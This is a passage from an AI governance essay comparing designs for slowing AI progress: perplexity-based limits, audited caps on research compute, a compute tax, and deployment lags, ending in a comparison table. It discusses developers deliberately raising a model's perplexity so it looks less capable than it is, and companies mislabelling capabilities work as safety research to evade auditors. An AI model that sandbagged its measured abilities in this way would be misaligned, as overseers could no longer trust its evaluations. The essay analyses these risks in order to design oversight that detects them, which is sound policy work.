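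The test text is harder to standardise. Microsoft could report a comparable score only because its model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the test. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider different laboratories' scores directly comparable and expects to need other test data as well as bits per byte.

A company that trains on a lot of code will tend to predict code better, even if its model is no better at anything else. Pachocki accepts that predicting code is a poor measure of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do, given what OpenAI trained them on. An agency could average the scores over many kinds of text, but it would have to decide how much weight to give each kind and find text that no developer had trained on. Other companies haven't trained on OpenAI's private code, but they might not accept a rival's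 code as the test for a binding limit.

### Gains that the score leaves out

The limit would also miss much of what developers do after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. Teaching a model to reason at length before answering greatly increases what it can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. In OpenAI's plot, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have permitted most of what OpenAI achieved in those years.

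In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI was suggesting that companies could do as much post-training as they liked. Manheim agreed that a limit on pretraining alone was fundamentally insufficient, and wanted to start with a stop to all training until developers had agreed on rules.

OpenAI could reply that Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". A second limit could apply to benchmark scores or to the compute spent on post-training. The limit on the base model could also be stricter, to leave room for later improvements. At the illustrative rate of 3% per doubling, leaving room for a further 10x gain in post-training would mean tightening a limit of 0.70 to about 0.77. OpenAI already has a model at 0.76, which is past that limit.

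Even for base models, a lower score doesn't always mean a better model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that when a new model is more confident than an old one, its accuracy has to rise by a matching amount for it to get a lower perplexity. Suppose two models answer questions that have two possible answers. The first always gives its chosen answer a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time, so its loss is 0.61. The second always gives its chosen answer a probability of 95% but is right only 75% of the time. Its loss is 0.79, because each confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. If a regulator restricted models with a loss below 0.70, it would restrict the less accurate model and not the other.

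Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could exploit this gap, because he thinks it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer wants. Manheim thinks a base model's score is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but accepts that a developer could easily sabotage it on one particular test. Under a level limit, then, a developer gains nothing by splitting a discovery but might gain by making a model look worse than it is. Inspectors could compare each model's score with its performance on ordinary tasks and investigate any model that does much better on those tasks than expected from its loss.

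### What happens when the limit rises

If developers keep improving their methods while the limit holds their models back, they accumulate progress that they can't use until the limit is lifted. Researchers call this an overhang. Suppose the limit stays at 0.70 for two years and methods improve 3x a year. When the limit ends, the same chips provide 9 times as much effective compute, and at 3% per doubling the next model would score about 0.64. That step is as large as the one from 0.76 to 0.70, but a developer could take it in a single training run. Any extra chips bought in the meantime would make the step larger.

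AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets two conditions for this kind of jump. Someone has to reverse or evade the restriction suddenly, and progress has to be able to return to roughly where it would have been without the restriction. Pachocki's plan for successive limits addresses the first condition, since developers would move in stages and meet a new milestone before each new limit.

The stages would have to become smaller over time. Some tokens in any text are impossible to predict, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.6, the drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while a drop of the same size from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss remaining at that point. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger jumps in ability as models approach the floor, so a limit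 that fell by the same amount each year would permit increasingly large jumps.

A gradual schedule doesn't help if someone evades it. Stein-Perlman worries that China could steal the methods American companies had accumulated, which would probably end the slowdown suddenly. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, so the limit might last a long time while the overhang kept growing.

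In the earlier essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero argues that the overhang also makes enforcement harder every year, because passing the ceiling becomes cheaper, more people can do it, and the reward for breaking the agreement grows. Calero adds that time is most valuable when models are close to a dangerous ability, because researchers can then study something like the real danger. A limit that ends before that point could leave society with less time there than no limit would, if progress is still catching up when models reach it.

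Governments that wanted to keep a ceiling in place for long would eventually have to let models advance or slow the progress that creates the overhang. Calero thinks broad controls on published research or on chip factories would have serious downsides, and prefers to restrict the computing power that companies use for research.

### Capping the compute used for research

The most detailed proposal for limiting research inputs comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, that independent auditors check the disclosures, and that companies then move chips away from research that makes AI more capable.

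In their example, an unrestricted company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities, mostly for research and development but including 2% for serving customers whose conversations it then uses in training. After reallocation, capabilities work takes 20%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for misuse monitoring and for other research, such as safety work, each rise from 4% to 11%. The chips keep running and earning money, which may make this limit easier for a company to accept than one that leaves them idle.

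Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by one year. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI so fast that progress escapes control. They doubt that a year is enough and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable. One of their two suggestions for this is MIRI's international agreement. They published quickly and aren't very confident in any single detail.

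A cap on the share of compute also loosens as companies buy chips. Reducing capabilities work from 66% of a company's compute to 15% cuts the compute for that work by a factor of 4.4. If the company doubled its chips every year, it would regain its original research compute in 2.1 years while staying within the cap. To keep research slow for longer, the government would have to lower the percentage or cap research compute at a fixed amount.

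*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some theoretical support for limiting compute. In its model, the length of task that AI systems can complete depends on compute and algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments. Halving the growth rate of compute then also halves the growth rate of task length. The paper acknowledges that its central assumption is contestable, because it rules out AI systems speeding up software progress without more chips. Restrictions on research compute would matter most if they could do this, but the model can't show whether the restrictions would work.

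### Why labels replace splitting

An input limit counts the chip-hours an experiment uses, whatever the experiment finds, so ten experiments of 1,000 chip-hours use as much of the allowance as one of 10,000. A company gains nothing by dividing a 10x discovery into six papers, because the chip-hours have already been counted and it doesn't need permission to publish. Nobody has to measure a 1% gain, find a reference recipe, or decide whether to judge gains by loss or by benchmarks.

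A company could do more capabilities research than a cap allows by labelling some of it as safety research. If the cap were 15% of total compute and the company mislabelled another 5%, it could use 20% for capabilities research, a third more than the limit.

Larsen and Dean define capabilities compute broadly, as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. This includes compute for experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and the company's own use of AI to support these activities. They admit that the term is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. For example, engineers can use an evaluation that shows where a model reasons badly to decide what to fix. Larsen and Dean think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't greatly improve capabilities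 with the permitted compute.

Dean and Larsen's full proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), explains how auditors might find mislabelled work. Companies would log each job with its owner, chip type, chip-hours and the model or data it used. AI systems and people would classify the jobs. Companies might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects labelled as non-capabilities work. They would choose these projects at random, giving larger ones a higher chance of selection.

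If a tenth of the compute with that label went to capabilities, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one capabilities project 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45% for one report and higher over several. These figures assume that a reader would recognise the project from its description, which would be difficult because a company hiding a training experiment would also choose how to describe it.

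Dean and Larsen consider their basic auditing method too weak for an actual slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, actual capabilities work under a 15% cap could reach 21%, or 1.4 times the limit. They worry most about mislabelling and about work done on computers outside the company's logs, and warn that both can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, a manager under pressure may classify every doubtful project as safety research.

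An error of 1.4x is still less serious than the errors in a cumulative budget, because it doesn't compound. If an auditor misses 6% of compute every year, companies do the same modest amount of excess research each year, although they keep whatever they discover.

### Cheap experiments and research elsewhere

The main objection to this approach is that good ideas may not need many chips. Barnett found that about half of the innovations in his catalogue took no more than 8 H100s to develop. If a company with 100,000 chips could use only 15% of them for capabilities research, it would still have 15,000, enough to run almost 2,000 such experiments at once. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun achieved most of their gains with even less compute.

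Barnett expects researchers who are short of compute to turn to smaller experiments, so an input limit could reduce total progress while increasing the share that comes from drift.

How much a cap on research compute reduces the total gain from small improvements depends on how many of them fail at larger scale, because the cap limits the large tests that would reveal those failures. The cap would also limit AI agents, since they need chips too and Larsen and Dean count that use as capabilities work. A company therefore couldn't make up for having fewer experiments by running unlimited AI researchers. Human researchers could still think of ideas that need little testing, but the evidence so far doesn't show how much progress they could make that way.

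Research outside the covered companies would also continue. Calero notes in passing that limits on each company might not be enough, since published work and ideas that spread between companies would still raise everyone's efficiency, and that a limit on the whole field might then be necessary. As with a research budget, someone would have to divide the allowance between companies, countries and universities. Limits on each company also bind the leaders first and let their rivals catch up.

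An input limit works better than a budget when a company keeps a method secret, because an auditor can count chip-hours without knowing what the company discovered. The auditor would still miss chip-hours used on hidden clusters.

### A cap with a tax below it

Calero proposes a hard cap on the total compute that a company may use for research in a year. Below the cap, a progressive tax would make each further unit of research compute more expensive. The tax would start at a threshold high enough to exempt small companies. The proposal would also cap the compute used in any single training run.

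Calero argues that the right instrument depends on how harm grows with capability. If the danger arrives suddenly at some level, a cap keeps companies below that level more reliably than a tax. If harm rises smoothly, as it might with social disruption, a tax lets the most valuable research continue and discourages the rest. As methods improve, companies will be willing to pay more for the same compute, so a fixed-rate tax releases some of the overhang but also slows research less each year. Governments could raise a company's cap if it showed that it could manage faster progress safely.

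The limit on single runs is partly meant to stop companies from using a whole year's allowance on one huge model. It also makes mislabelling harder, because a company can pass off many small jobs as customer service more easily than a training run that uses thousands of chips for weeks. But final training runs take only about a tenth of research compute, according to an estimate for one company in one year, so this limit wouldn't help detect most of the work that a company might hide.

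Splitting is a problem here too, because a company could divide itself to reduce its tax. If the tax began at 10,000 chips' worth of research, four firms of that size would pay nothing, while one firm with 40,000 chips would pay on 30,000. Calero therefore suggests counting related entities together. This is simpler than linking research results, because ownership is easier to establish than a connection between two papers, and the EU already counts whole corporate groups when it reviews mergers. Calero would also count compute that a company rents or buys as a service if the results help its research.

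Calero isn't sure that governments should slow AI down, and offers the plan in case they have to. The Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, shares some of this caution. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would first set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, then encourage companies to move resources to safer work only once they passed one. Such a plan needs a measure of capability to start the limit, which brings back the problem with perplexity, but in a smaller form because the measure would only have to be good enough to decide when to begin.

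### Waiting before using a new model

Another way to slow research without judging its results is a deployment lag, a required wait between the end of a model's training and its use. In the form discussed alongside compute caps, the wait applies to a company's use of the model in its own AI research. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would help auditors check that the company waits, because the logs would record which model each internal job ran and which research jobs it started. Stein-Perlman ranks deployment lags second among ways to slow AI, behind compute caps.

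A delay before a company uses its best model for research weakens the feedback from better models to faster research. If methods improve 3x a year, a six-month delay keeps the company's AI researchers about 1.7x behind its best model in effective compute, compared with 3.2x if methods improve 10x a year. The same delay therefore has a greater effect when progress is faster, and this calculation doesn't require an estimate of A.

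Splitting a discovery into small pieces doesn't avoid the wait, because the wait applies to the model that contains them. But if a company updated its model every week, the rule would have to define what counts as a new model. If a small update were treated as being as old as the model it changed, many updates could add up to a much better model that never waited. If every update started a new wait, even a minor security fix would take six months to reach researchers. The rule could count from the oldest version and compare the accumulated changes with it, but that would bring back the fixed reference and the difficulty of measuring gains.

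A lag also does nothing about drift from human researchers, who can keep publishing and combining improvements while they wait. A compute cap at least slows their experiments that need many chips. However, a lag lets a company use all its chips, and an auditor only needs to check dates and model versions, not decide whether each project is capabilities research.

Delaying public release is a different policy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that it doesn't slow how fast capabilities grow, since the company can keep using its models internally. It might still slow rivals abroad, because they learn from released models. The article gives the example of Chinese companies for whom such learning is worth about six months of progress. If American companies delayed every release by six months, the Chinese companies would lose about six months of newer models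 to learn from.

### The five designs compared

The table assumes that the agency can inspect declared laboratories and their chips but might not find hidden clusters. "Minor research" means work such as the student's 1.02x result.

| Design | Splitting | Drift | Secret research | Burden on minor research | Ease of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-result threshold | Permits every piece below the threshold | Permits all of it | Misses methods that inspectors don't find | Light, unless the threshold is close to 1x | One comparison per result, but small gains disappear in random variation and the gain depends on scale |
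| Aggregation rule | Stops one laboratory, but not pieces from unconnected firms | Misses most of it unless the rule links strangers | Misses methods that inspectors don't find | Falls on the last linked researcher | As hard as a per-result threshold, and the agency must also prove the links |
| Cumulative budget | Counts the total, so the division doesn't matter | Counts it if the agency tests the best combined recipe | Misses methods left out of that recipe | Heavy if the agency bans further gains, light at first if it lowers the compute cap instead | Hard, because errors in the estimate of A compound |
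| Level limit | Counts the finished model, so the division doesn't matter | Caps its effect on tested models, but reaching the limit gets cheaper | Covers secret methods in tested models, but not hidden models | None | Easy for one model, but hard to compare across companies, and perplexity misses post-training |
| Input limit | Counts chip-hours, so splitting results gains nothing, though companies may divide themselves | Slows research that needs many chips, but not cheap or outside research | Covers secret methods, but not hidden chips | None for groups too small to be covered | Chip-hours are easy to count, but classifying the work is open to dispute |
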